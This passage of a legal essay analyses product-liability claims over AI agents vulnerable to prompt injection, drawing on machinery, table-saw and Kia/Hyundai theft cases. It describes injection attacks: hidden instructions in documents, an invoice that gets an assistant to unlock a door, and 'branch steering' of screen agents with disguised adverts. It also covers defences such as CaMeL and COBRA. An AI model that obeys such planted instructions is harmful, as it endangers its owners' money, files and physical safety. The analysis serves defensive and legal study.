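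Attackers can also target the owner. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward a file to a false address. If the agent repeats that instruction in a summary, a person may follow it.

### Agents that work through a screen

CaMeL depends on tools with clear names. A call to `pay` is obviously a payment. But many agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, and the same click might close an advertisement or transfer money. The planner also has to write its program without seeing the screen.

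In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average program grew from about 52 lines on AgentDojo to 213, with roughly 40 points where it could branch. The protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks.

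Hidden text still could not add a new action, but an attacker could influence which of the prepared paths the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its program included a step for handling cookie notices. Using a second model to check the screen did not reliably prevent this.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) presents a successor called COBRA. COBRA attaches limits to each path in the program, such as the sites the agent may contact and the details it may send. Software then checks the web request that a click produces instead of trying to interpret the click. Branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 tests against the earlier design and in none against COBRA. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of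 138 harmless runs.

These results depend on an approved list of what each website can do. With only a list of permitted sites, COBRA stopped none of 14 attacks that misused the site the user had asked for, but with the detailed lists it stopped them all. Most sites don't publish detailed lists, and a list that someone else compiles needs updating whenever the site changes. COBRA also can't verify a price that appears on the screen but not in the web request, so an advertisement showing a false price might still mislead a shopping agent.

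### What the restrictions cost

The biggest drawback of restricting an agent is that it completes fewer tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. With Claude Sonnet 5 in every role, COBRA completed 38.8% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent. Wang and colleagues tested other defences that restrict an agent's actions and found that some refused so readily that the agent was unusable for complex tasks.

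The restrictions also slow the agent down. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight defences. On screen-based tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that their version used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that sellers use to measure and charge for a model's work. The delay would matter for a shop's customer-service agent, but hardly at all for an agent that pays a family's bills overnight.

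Someone also has to write the policies. A large company may have hundreds of tools, each needing its own rules, and Tallam and Miller expect those rules to become inconsistent. A household assistant with an inbox, a payment tool, a file store and a lock needs only a few rules. Adapting CaMeL to screens took far more work. Foerster and colleagues estimate that it took about as much as building an ordinary screen-using agent.

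A rough calculation shows why the owner should not propose more than she needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family gives the assistant 300 tasks a year and that a CaMeL-style design fails at an extra 13.4% of them. If each failure costs two minutes of the owner's time, valued at $30 an hour, the yearly cost is

300 × 0.134 × $1 = $40.20

That is ten times the $4 a year that a typical user lost to theft in the earlier calculation for version A. For version C, the design would be worth its cost only if it prevented at least one $500,000 injury a year for every 12,400 or so users. By contrast, the family loses almost nothing if the assistant can't operate the lock while it handles email, and that restriction would have prevented the same injury.

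### Whether a restricted agent is the same product

The alternative design must still be the same kind of product, so the seller will say that the owner is describing a weaker assistant that customers would not want. This argument is more convincing the more she proposes to limit what the assistant can do.

A limit on one power is easy to defend because the product can keep all its features. An assistant barred from opening the door while it reads email, for example, can still open it when the owner asks. Claude Code's sandbox also undermines the objection that limits bring back the interruptions customers buy agents to avoid. It cut permission prompts by 84%, so the agent worked more independently than it had without the sandbox.

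Rebuilding the whole assistant around CaMeL is more open to challenge. Some people want an agent because they don't know in advance what needs doing. A request like "Read the school's emails and sort out whatever they want" is difficult to plan without seeing the emails. The planner could prepare for a form, a payment and a calendar entry, but it could not do whatever the school asked. A seller could reasonably argue that an assistant that refuses such requests is a different product.

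The owner's request to pay whatever is due is much easier to plan, because every bill involves the same steps. She should therefore test the alternative on the tasks people mainly buy the assistant for, since a benchmark average may include many jobs that a household never needs and some that a different architecture could handle easily. SecureClaw's completion rate was about nine points below an undefended agent's, which would help her show that structural protection need not make an agent useless.

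### Security guidance as evidence of custom

A claimant will want to show that careful companies already limit their agents in these ways. Anthropic's account is the most useful evidence because it describes products people can use. Anthropic also concedes that protection built into the model "will never be 100% effective, which is why it can't stand alone." A seller that relied on training alone would have to explain why it disagreed.

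Other companies give similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns business customers that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells them to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. Meta's rule has been public since October 2025. Nikolaou and colleagues report that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has identified prompt injection as the most significant risk for such agents. Anthropic also refers readers to guidance from six government agencies on adopting agents, and to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the American standards agency.

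This material is better evidence of what sellers knew than of what they customarily did. Meta illustrates its rule with hypothetical agents, and a standards project is not yet an industry practice. OpenAI's guide is written for corporate security teams, so a seller might cite it to argue that limiting an agent is the deployer's job, but that argument fails for households, which have no security team. Anthropic concluded that the strength of the isolation should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent, so it gave office workers using Cowork a firmer boundary than it gave programmers.

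Even a clear industry custom would not decide the case, because the Third Restatement's commentary treats industry practice as relevant but not conclusive. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The assistant's owner can therefore win even if most household assistants have unrestricted access to the lock. Equally, a seller that ignored the Rule of Two could defend itself by proving that it had made the assistant safe another way.

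Guidance can also help establish when a design became feasible. In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed separating the planner from the reader, and CaMeL's code is publicly available. COBRA is too recent to show that an assistant sold in early 2026 was defective. Basic file and network restrictions are much older than AI agents, so a seller would struggle to argue that they were beyond the state of the art.

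### The claims that limits suit best

Limited authority is the owner's strongest alternative design in version C. Paying a bill never requires opening a door, so the seller could have separated the two powers and still given the family everything it wanted from each. With this design, she also doesn't have to prove that she would have read a prompt carefully.

Version B is nearly as strong, because sorting an inbox rarely requires the power to delete photographs permanently. The same is true for the developer whose coding agent erased his disk while updating some software, because a sandbox that confined changes to the project's folder would have protected everything else on the disk. Someone whose browser agent sent private files to a stranger could propose blocking the agent's access to local files, a restriction Perplexity eventually added to Comet.

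Syed and colleagues suggest matching safeguards to the likely consequences of failure. They rate managing financial accounts as high risk and scheduling as moderate risk. This supports stricter limits on the assistant's payment tool than on its calendar, but such limits do not solve the problem in version A, where the dangerous act and the useful one are both payments.

Limits on an agent's authority do the least to help the parent whose shopping agent bought a recalled car seat. The agent's task was to buy a seat, and it had to read shops' pages to find one. A spending cap or a list of trusted shops would not have prevented the purchase if the seat was cheap and the shop was genuine. The parent would do better to argue that the agent should have checked the recall list, or shown her the exact model before paying.

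## How courts have treated general-purpose tools

The seller will also answer all these proposed designs by saying that its agent does so many different jobs that no single safeguard suits them all, so the buyer should choose the safeguards. Makers of industrial machinery have used this defence for more than fifty years. It has worked best where the buyer knew the job well and the safeguard would have interfered with some normal work, and worst where one device would have protected everybody.

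### One device for every use

In June 1966, John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high school student, was working at a New Jersey factory. He placed metal discs by hand in a ten-ton punch press and pressed a foot pedal to bring down a ram that punched holes in them. After about 270 discs in 40 minutes, he reached back to straighten one just as his foot touched the pedal, and the ram crushed his right hand. Havir, the manufacturer, had shipped the press with no safety device except a guard on the flywheel.

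The lower courts ruled for Havir because buyers customarily fitted their own guards, and the right guard depended on the job. Bexiga's engineer admitted the custom but testified that buyers "almost never" followed it. He described two safety devices that the industry already knew. A gate in front of the ram would have to come off for some jobs, such as punching holes in a long pipe. But a pair of buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the press, would suit all its normal uses.

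In *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972), the New Jersey Supreme Court revived the claim. The court refused to leave safety devices to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser" (quoted in Casebriefs, *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.*). The manufacturer had to install them where feasible, unless they would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

The household assistant's seller would be in Havir's position if it connected the agent to the front door and left the family to add an approval step. The owner should look for a safeguard equivalent to the two buttons. Requiring the assistant to ask before unlocking the door is a good candidate because it doesn't affect paying bills or filing messages. A rule that the assistant must ignore everything strangers write is more like the gate in front of the ram, because the family would have to remove it before the assistant could pay anyone.

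### When the buyer knows the job better

New York courts have trusted buyers more. In 1972 a logging worker lost control of a loader, a vehicle for lifting and carrying heavy material. It left a slippery road and tipped against a telephone pole, which pinned him in the driver's seat, and he died several days later. His employer had bought the loader without a roll-over frame, which the manufacturer could have obtained from another company.

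Simons (1978), in *Biss v. Tenneco, Inc.*, held that the manufacturer and the dealer had done their duty by telling the buyer, an employer, that a rollover frame was available. Because the danger of rolling over depends on the site and the job, the employer was "in the best position to exercise an intelligent judgment" about whether the frame was worth its cost.

A federal appeals court faced a harder problem the same year, because two companies had built the product. Jesus Garcia Verge worked on a garbage crew in the Virgin Islands. His truck reversed without warning and pinned him against a garbage can, breaking his leg. Ford had made the cab and chassis, and another company, Leach, had then shortened the chassis and added the compactor. A jury awarded Verge $75,000 against Ford because the truck had no backup buzzer.

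Higginbotham (1978), in *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.*, accepted that the finished garbage truck was defective but overturned the award against Ford. To decide whether Ford or Leach, which had converted Ford's chassis into a garbage truck, should have fitted a reversing buzzer, he considered the custom of the trade, which company knew more about the danger, and at what stage fitting the device was most practical. The evidence of custom was unclear, but the other two factors pointed to Leach. It had been in the garbage truck business since 1932, whereas buyers could use Ford's chassis for many purposes. A truck with a flat bed and a clear view behind, for example, would not have needed a buzzer. There was also no evidence that Ford could tell which chassis would become garbage trucks.

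Higginbotham distinguished *Bexiga* because one safety device in that case could have served every use of the press. Whether one safeguard can cover every use matters more to an agent's seller than how many uses the product has.

### Three conditions for leaving a safeguard optional

The law professor Ausness observes that product liability law often allows manufacturers to sell safety equipment as an option. The leading test comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). Concetta Scarangella, a school bus driver, was severely injured when a colleague reversed a bus into her in their employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever the bus reversed. The employer's president, who had more than 30 years in the business, turned it down because "it screams" and the neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to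 use the horn instead.

The court ruled for the manufacturer. Under its test, a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions are met:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the device is available.
- The product has some normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device in the use the buyer has in mind.

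Manufacturers do not always meet these conditions. In the New York Appellate Division's *Beemer v. Deere & Co.* (2005), a worker driving a tractor hit his head and neck on its roll guard. His employer had allegedly refused a taller guard, but the court let the case proceed because Deere had not identified normal uses in which the shorter guard was reasonably safe. In another New York tractor case, the court rejected the defence because the manufacturer had not shown that the buyer actually knew about the option.

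Other states' rules vary. ALFA International's *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished* describes *Parks v. Ariens* (2016), in which a riding mower tipped over and killed its driver. A federal appeals court applying Iowa law accepted the manufacturer's argument that an informed buyer could choose whether to add a roll-over frame. Minnesota's stricter rule lets a manufacturer leave the choice to the buyer only if the product has several uses and the safety device would impair at least one of them.

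Offering a safeguard as an option also carries a risk for the seller. ALFA International points out that the claimant no longer needs an expert to invent a safer design, because the manufacturer has already developed and sold one. If the household assistant has an "ask before unlocking" setting that is off by default, the owner can use that setting to prove that the safeguard was feasible. The parties would then dispute who should have switched it on.

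### The rented loader

The test becomes harder to apply when the buyer hands the product to someone else. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader for two days to clear land on his family's property. A small tree, still rooted, slid past the loader's bucket into the open cab and crushed him.

Bobcat sold a kit with a thick plastic door that might have saved him. It cost $800 to $1,000, about 4% of the loader's roughly $22,000 price. The kit came as standard with attachments that throw debris, such as a brush saw. Bobcat did not recommend it for use with the bucket because the door made it harder for the operator to see and get out. The rental centre had never bought the kit. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental centre and a quarter each to the manufacturer and its distributor.

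In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, DiFiore ordered a new trial for the two Bobcat companies in 2019. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors to consider whether the loader was safe for the "rental market" rather than for its intended and foreseeable uses. The judge had also wrongly assumed that *Scarangella* could never apply to rentals. A rental company may know its customers well and refuse to rent a machine for an unsuitable job. It also has reason to be careful because an injured customer can sue it. If every rented loader needed every safety device made for its 150 possible attachments, occasional users might not be able to afford one.

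DiFiore left open whether Bobcat met the three conditions, and held only that it was entitled to argue the point at a new trial if the evidence supported it. Judge Rivera, the lone dissenter, would have upheld the verdict. She thought the renter was the one who needed to understand the risk, since the rental centre had no control over how he used the loader. The centre's employees had testified that they learned about the door only after Fasolas died. None of the 20 items on the delivery checklist mentioned the door by name. Rivera doubted that a weekend gardener could weigh the risks of construction machinery after a five-minute explanation.

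Suppose a landlord deploys an assistant that tenants use to pay bills and let in visitors, and has declined the seller's optional approval step for unlocking doors. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask what the landlord knew about hidden instructions and about the tenants' use of the assistant. Rivera would ask what the tenants knew. Her approach suits this case better because a landlord cannot question everyone who might email a tenant, whereas the rental centre could at least ask a customer what he planned to do with the loader.

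### Table saws and the price of a safer design

A safeguard that would benefit every user may still make the product too expensive or awkward. Table saws are a good test because a safer design already worked. In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, which passes a small electric current through the blade. When a hand touches the blade, the current changes and a brake stops the blade almost instantly. Cosgrave Law (2014) notes that each activation destroys the brake and the blade, though the owner can replace both.

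In 2005, Carlos Osorio's hand slipped into the blade of a small, portable Ryobi saw on a construction site. The saw had cost $179, and Gass testified that his braking system would add less than $150 to the price, an increase of up to 84%. Ryobi argued that the system would also make the saw larger and heavier. Gass conceded that wet wood could set off the brake by mistake, and the parties disagreed about whether such a small saw could absorb the force of a sudden stop.

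The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and Torruella (2011) upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* Cost and weight were for the jury to consider, and neither defeated the claim as a matter of law. Ryobi also argued that Osorio was really attacking every cheap, portable saw. Torruella disagreed because Osorio had proposed a specific alternative, which the two sides had debated for hours. He contrasted Osorio's claim with an earlier one that cigarettes were defective simply because their risks outweighed their usefulness.

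The ruling helps a claimant whose proposed safer agent would cost more or work more slowly. But it applied Massachusetts law, which may not always require evidence of an alternative design. Other courts have been more protective of cheap or unusual products. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), which Ryobi cited, a federal appeals court refused to hold a Volkswagen microbus to the crash safety standard of an ordinary car, because buyers had chosen it for its low price and space.

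Benjamin Fortune lost a claim much like Osorio's. He hurt himself in 2012 on a Ryobi saw that came with a blade guard but no flesh detection. In *Fortune v. Techtronic Industries North America*, Stewart (2015) ended his case without a trial. Nicholson (2015) explains that the judge thought an ordinary consumer could appreciate the danger, and that the missing technology did not make the saw unreasonably dangerous. The household assistant's owner has a good answer to this reasoning, because hidden text is not an obvious danger like a spinning blade.

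A claim can also fail because an expert prepared poorly. Midpage's *Hilaire v. DeWalt Industrial Tool Co.* summarises a 2014 case in which a construction worker's expert proposed four alternatives, including SawStop, but had tested none of them. The judge excluded his opinions and ruled for DeWalt. In *Petersen v. Raymond*, which reached the Tenth Circuit (2021), an expert submitted a 76-page report but could say only that a door, in general, would have been safer. The trial judge excluded that opinion because it did not describe a specific door. An expert who tells a court that an AI assistant needed "a confirmation step" could also have that opinion excluded unless he builds one.

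The two sides may also disagree about what the design change would cost. In *Nathan v. Techtronics Industries Co., Ltd* (Justia), the claimant estimated $50 to $100, while the manufacturer predicted a complete redesign and a much heavier, more expensive saw. With an agent, the parties are more likely to argue about lost usefulness, which is another reason for the owner to propose a narrow change.

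A New York court went further and rejected, as a matter of law, a claim that a saw should have had an interlock, a device that stops the saw from running unless its guard is in place. The claim failed because the interlock would have made the saw unusable for some cuts, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* (2015). A later appeals court acknowledged that ruling but allowed an interlock claim about a router, another cutting tool, to go ahead (New York Appellate Digest, 2022). The second approach makes more sense for software, which can require approval for one action without blocking the others.

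Patents are a further complication. Cosgrave Law reports that more than 50 patents covered SawStop's brake, and that no other manufacturer had accepted its offer of a licence by 2014. Bosch produced a rival system, but SawStop complained of patent infringement, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission ordered certain Bosch products excluded from the country (Stuart, 2017, *Court Rules in Favor of SawStop Over Bosch Reaxx*). *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) objected to SawStop acting as a "gatekeeper" after it sued another competitor.

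If the patent holder offers licences, a jury can treat the fee as part of the safer design's cost. A manufacturer that was refused a licence has a much better excuse for not using the design. An agent's seller might have this excuse for not using a competitor's patented method of detecting attacks. It would struggle to give the same excuse for leaving out an approval button or a limit on file access, since both ideas are older than the 20 years a patent normally lasts.

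### The model maker, the agent seller and the deployer

Many agents resemble Verge's garbage truck, because one company makes the model and another builds it into a finished product. The Third Restatement deals with such products in section 5, its rule on component parts. The maker of a component is liable in either of two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
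- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A model maker will argue that its model is like Ford's chassis. A model that only drafts poems cannot open anyone's door, even if hidden text completely misleads it. The danger arises when an integrator, the company that builds the model into an agent, connects it to an inbox and a lock. This argument is a strong defence if the model resists injection about as well as could reasonably be expected.

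But the comparison has limits. There was no direct evidence that Ford knew its chassis were becoming garbage trucks, whereas the big developers test their models as agents and publish the results. A model maker that advertises its model for agents can hardly claim that this use was unexpected. Some safeguards also suit nearly every use, as the two buttons did in *Bexiga*. Training a model to rank instructions by source helps every integrator whose agent reads outside text, and an integrator that rents access to the model usually cannot do that training itself. If a model maker omitted this training, a claimant could argue that the model was defective before anyone built anything with it.

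Higginbotham's factors of expertise and practicality suggest this division for version C:

| Missing safeguard | Who should answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions by source | Model maker | It controls the training, which benefits all its customers |
| Labelling the invoice as outside text | Agent seller | Its software passes the invoice to the model |
| Keeping the lock out of reach during email tasks | Agent seller | It chose to connect the lock to the assistant |
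| Choosing who may approve visitors to a building | Deployer, if the seller provides the control | It knows the building and the people in it |

The second part of section 5 matters when a model maker does more than supply the model. If its engineers helped design the lock feature or decide which actions needed approval, they may have substantially participated in the integration. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component is not enough by itself, so publishing instructions for connecting tools probably would not make a model maker liable for every agent that uses them. A company that sells a finished agent built on its own model is both the component supplier and the integrator, so it cannot shift blame to a separate integrator.

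The agent seller is usually the easiest defendant for the injured person to sue. It sold the finished product, so it is responsible for defects in the parts and in how it combined them. It may then try to recover some of that money from the model maker, if their contract allows it. If a deployer removed a gate that the seller had installed, the seller can argue that the deployer substantially changed the product. A deployer that gives the agent to customers may be liable as a distributor, as the rental centre was. One that uses the agent only for its own work is more likely to face a negligence claim.

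### Three kinds of buyer

The *Scarangella* conditions produce different results for a family, a business and a programmer. They apply only if the seller offered the safeguard, so a seller that never built one cannot rely on them.

The owner of the household assistant almost certainly does not meet the first condition, because she doesn't know the product thoroughly and was not "actually aware" of a setting she never saw. The seller might satisfy the second condition, because some families would use the assistant only with their own calendars and shopping lists. It would probably fail on the third, because the owner can't estimate how often strangers plant instructions or how often the assistant follows them. A seller that leaves the approval gate off by default should therefore expect to defend that choice as its own. Consumers who turn it off themselves have made more of a choice, but they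 may know no more about the danger.

Suppose a warehouse buys an enterprise agent that reads suppliers' emails and operates the loading-bay doors. The administrator turns off the approval step because it keeps drivers waiting at night. Hidden text in a delivery note then makes the agent lower a door onto a worker. The administrator resembles the president of the bus company, who also made a considered decision about a nuisance he understood.

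The seller's case depends on what the administrator knew. It would be strong if the seller had explained prompt injection, provided realistic attack success rates and pointed out the approval setting that she turned off. It would be weak if approval was one of 200 options in a control panel and, like the door missing from Bobcat's checklist, was never pointed out to her. The seller must also identify a normal use that is reasonably safe without approval, such as use in a warehouse where the agent reads only messages from the company's own staff.

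The result may seem harsh for the worker, who had no say. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their employers for negligence, so if the seller escapes liability, the worker may receive only a limited compensation payment. ALFA International suggests some courts may be reluctant to apply the doctrine for this reason. DiFiore, however, found no requirement that the buyer be the person at risk.

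A company that sells programmers a toolkit for building agents has the best claim to the defence. Its customers choose the model, tools and permissions, and many of them build agents that never read text from strangers. If the toolkit includes a sandbox and clearly explains when to use it, a professional who leaves it out is in much the same position as Leach.

Even so, the toolkit should not make every agent less secure than it needs to be. If it passes web pages to the model as though the user had typed them, labelling them correctly would help every customer without interfering with anyone's work. *Bexiga* suggests that the toolkit's seller should be liable for that omission, even if it expected programmers to correct it. The family that buys the agent will never have heard of the toolkit, so it will probably sue the company whose name is on the product.

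### Machines that take orders from strangers

None of these machines accepted instructions from anyone outside the business or household using it. A loader, for example, moves when the person in the seat operates the controls. This difference from an AI agent matters most for the third *Scarangella* condition, which concerns the buyer's intended use. The owner of the household assistant intended it to pay bills, but a stranger chose to use it on her front door. The bus company could instruct its drivers on how to reverse, whereas the buyer of an agent can't control what strangers write to it.

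Having many functions is also more dangerous in an agent than in a loader. Someone who rents a loader with a bucket is in no danger from a brush saw that was left at the shop. If an agent has 150 tools connected, an attacker can choose among all of them, including those the owner has forgotten. An agent's versatility is therefore a reason to include safeguards, although it also means that one safeguard may not suit every job.

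Safeguards are easier to match to the job in software than in machinery. Bobcat included the door as standard with attachments that threw debris, but not with the bucket. An agent's seller can likewise include an approval step whenever a customer connects a lock. This adds almost no cost per copy, so DiFiore's worry that 150 sets of safety equipment would make a loader unaffordable hardly applies.

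The buyer of an agent that runs on the seller's computers may also know less about the danger than the buyers in these cases did. The logging employer in *Biss* knew the terrain, while the manufacturer had never seen it. The seller of such an agent may be able to detect attacks on thousands of customers, while each customer knows only about her own inbox. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines and keeps the records to itself may know more than the seller.

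Many machinery claims fail because the danger was obvious, and that defence is also weaker for AI agents open to prompt injection. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in *Miller v. CNH Industrial America*, the Tenth Circuit applied the defence to a failure-to-warn claim by a man who had jumped out of his moving tractor. But the court left room for claims in which AI, automation or an internet connection has made a once-obvious danger hard to see. For example, a family may not know that instructions hidden in an invoice can make their AI agent unlock the door.

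Two differences from Bexiga favour the seller of an AI agent. An attacker may study an approval step and look for a way round it, whereas the two buttons on Havir's press protected later operators from their own carelessness, which does not adapt to a safeguard. The seller can also blame a criminal for the harm, which Havir could not do.

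## When a criminal's act comes between the design and the harm

In version C, a stranger wrote the hidden text, and an intruder then came through the front door and hurt someone. Even if a jury thinks the assistant was badly designed, the seller will argue that the criminals caused the harm and that only they should pay.

Courts once readily accepted the argument that a criminal's act, rather than the design, was the legal cause of the harm. Most now ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the design unsafe. This test helps the owner, because an agent that obeys strangers is unsafe mainly because some strangers are criminals.

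### When a crime breaks the chain

The owner must prove that she would not have been harmed without the defect. She must also prove proximate cause, which means that the defect and the harm are connected closely enough that it is fair to make the seller pay. A superseding cause is a later act, such as a crime, that courts treat as breaking that connection.

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railroad tank car derailed, gasoline ran into the street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railroad had no duty to anticipate a crime.

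Under section 448 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a deliberate crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant should have realised that it was giving somebody the opportunity to commit one. Under section 449, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a company that sells a safe with a flimsy door can't defend itself by pointing out that a burglar broke the door.

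Section 449 refers to negligence, but courts have used the same reasoning in design cases. That reasoning fits prompt injection closely, because the owner complains that the assistant follows instructions from people who have no authority over it, and a design that prevented this would have been safer only because such people exist. The seller therefore needs to show that the crime in the owner's case differed in kind from the crimes a safer design would have guarded against.

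### *Moshi v. Kia*

In *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee (the Sixth Circuit) applied this reasoning to cars that criminals found easy to steal. In March 2023, a 16-year-old stole a Hyundai Elantra in Ohio and drove it into Donald Strench's car, leaving Strench with fractures and severe head injuries. That November, an unlicensed 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia Optima crashed into Matthew Moshi and killed him. Strench and Moshi's estate sued the manufacturers.

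According to their complaints, the cars lacked engine immobilizers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. An immobilizer costs about $170, and by 2015, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had one, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. The ignition assembly also broke apart easily, and a thief could turn the switch behind it with pliers or a USB cord. People with little skill could steal one of these cars in under 90 seconds. Both companies had praised immobilizers in earlier filings to regulators.

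Thefts of Kias and Hyundais in Milwaukee rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2021. In 2022, a how-to video on YouTube spread widely and started the "Kia Challenge", in which teenagers stole the cars for joyrides.

The district court dismissed both suits because of two Ohio Supreme Court decisions about drivers who left their keys in the ignition. In *Ross v. Nutt* (1964), a thief stole a car with the key left in it and injured someone while driving away. The Ohio Supreme Court held that the owner could not reasonably have expected the theft, let alone the accident. In *Pendrey v. Barnes* (1985), the victim produced government statistics showing that stolen cars tend to be involved in accidents. The Ohio Supreme Court again ruled for the owner, because it did not want to make every forgetful driver liable for whatever a thief did. The district court thought that if a thief's bad driving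 relieves the person who left the key in the car of liability, it must also relieve the company that built the car.

On appeal, Judge Bloomekatz, writing for the majority, disagreed. Ohio courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have foreseen, and a manufacturer is in a very different position from a driver. In the words of an earlier Ohio decision, a manufacturer has "an obligation to be an expert in its product". Ohio's product liability statute likewise defines a design's foreseeable risks as those a reasonable manufacturer should recognise. If theft-related crashes are among those risks, under section 449 the thief's conduct does not break the chain of causation.

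Evidence that theft leads to crashes was also old. The federal anti-theft standard for cars dates from 1968, and one of its stated aims is to reduce crashes resulting from theft. When regulators adopted it, they cited a finding that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. A jury could conclude that two large carmakers knew or should have known this, even if an ordinary driver did not.

The manufacturers said that nobody could have predicted a craze on social media. The majority replied that the manufacturers did not have to foresee exactly how the accidents would happen. The majority also refused to count the craze against them, because it began years after they built these cars.

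The court revived the design and warning claims but not the other two. The manufacturing defect claims failed because all the cars had the same weakness. The claims that the cars did not match the companies' statements about them failed because neither complaint identified a specific statement about safety. An agent's buyer may have a stronger claim of this kind if the seller promised that the agent would ask before taking certain actions.

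The Sixth Circuit was reviewing a dismissal, so it had to assume the complaints were true. It did not decide whether the cars were defective.

### Judge Murphy's dissent

Judge Murphy would have ended both cases because he read *Ross* and *Pendrey* as a rule that a thief's reckless driving breaks the causal chain, whatever the defendant knew. The *Pendrey* court did not dispute the accident statistics but said they should be put to the legislature. Ohio courts had also applied the rule to a car dealer, a construction company whose bulldozer destroyed a house, and a dairy whose milk truck was stolen, all of which probably knew more about theft than an ordinary driver.

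He also asked how a thief's act could break the chain of causation for an owner who left the key in the car but not for the manufacturer, which was further from the crash. On the majority's reasoning, the victims in *Ross* and *Pendrey* had sued the wrong people. He wondered whether, if foreseeability were enough, a bank could sue Kia after robbers used a stolen Kia as their getaway car.

His most general objection was that the majority treated two requirements as one. Ohio's statute requires a claimant to prove both that the design was defective and that the defect proximately caused the injury. If the risk that makes a design defective also establishes causation, the second requirement is redundant. Finally, he thought a federal court should not expand liability under state law when the state's own courts had not done so.

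Murphy has a strong argument about Ohio precedent, particularly the cases involving the dealer and the construction company. The majority has a better answer on the statute, which requires courts to judge a design's risks as a manufacturer would. The majority also noted that Ohio has allowed juries to divide damages in injury cases since 2003, so a careless defendant is less likely to pay for all the harm the thief caused.

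Even Murphy's approach could allow many injection claims. He thought theft was the only risk that counted against the carmakers under Ohio law, and he noted that the plaintiffs were not theft victims. The family in version B resembles the owner of a stolen car, because deleting the photographs is what the attacker made the assistant do. Version A is similar, although the economic loss rule is an obstacle there.

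Version C is more vulnerable to his objection because it involves two wrongs. The door opens because of hidden text, and then an intruder attacks someone, just as a thief takes a car and then drives it badly. The owner can reply that people lock their doors partly to keep violent strangers out. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held that a landlord could be liable after an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of her building, where crime had been rising while security declined. That duty came from the relationship between landlord and tenant, but the court readily treated assault as a predictable result of an unguarded entrance.

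### The question New York did not answer

Cities also sued over the thefts, because they had paid for the police work and repairs. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025) concerned 17 local governments in seven states, including five governments in New York. They admitted they could not bring product liability claims, because they were not users or consumers of the cars. Their negligence claims therefore depended on whether the manufacturers owed them any duty of care.

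The companies relied on the general rule that nobody has a duty to control third parties unless there is a special relationship, such as that between employer and employee. The cities replied that the companies had a duty to design their cars with care and had failed to do so before any thief was involved. They were not asking the companies to control thieves.

On 20 June 2025, the Ninth Circuit sent this question to New York's highest court, having decided that only that court could settle it under New York law. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025) reports that in a separate ruling the same day, the Ninth Circuit let cities in Ohio and Wisconsin proceed with their claims, holding that they had sufficiently alleged a duty of ordinary care. Judge Bade dissented from the New York order because she thought the federal anti-theft standard overrode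 the cities' negligence claims.

The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025) on 16 September, the day of the *Moshi* decision. Business groups then filed a brief urging the court not to base a duty to protect against crime on foreseeability alone. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, so the court apparently did not answer the question.

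The owner of the household assistant doesn't need an answer, because manufacturers have owed a duty to the users of their products since *MacPherson*. The answer would matter more to a city that spent money responding to a wave of burglaries involving hijacked assistants, or to a neighbour whose only loss was financial.

Other claims over the same cars have mostly ended in settlements or procedural rulings:

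- Insurers are trying to recover more than $1 billion that they say they owe drivers. In November 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Judge James Selna had found the thefts plausibly foreseeable.
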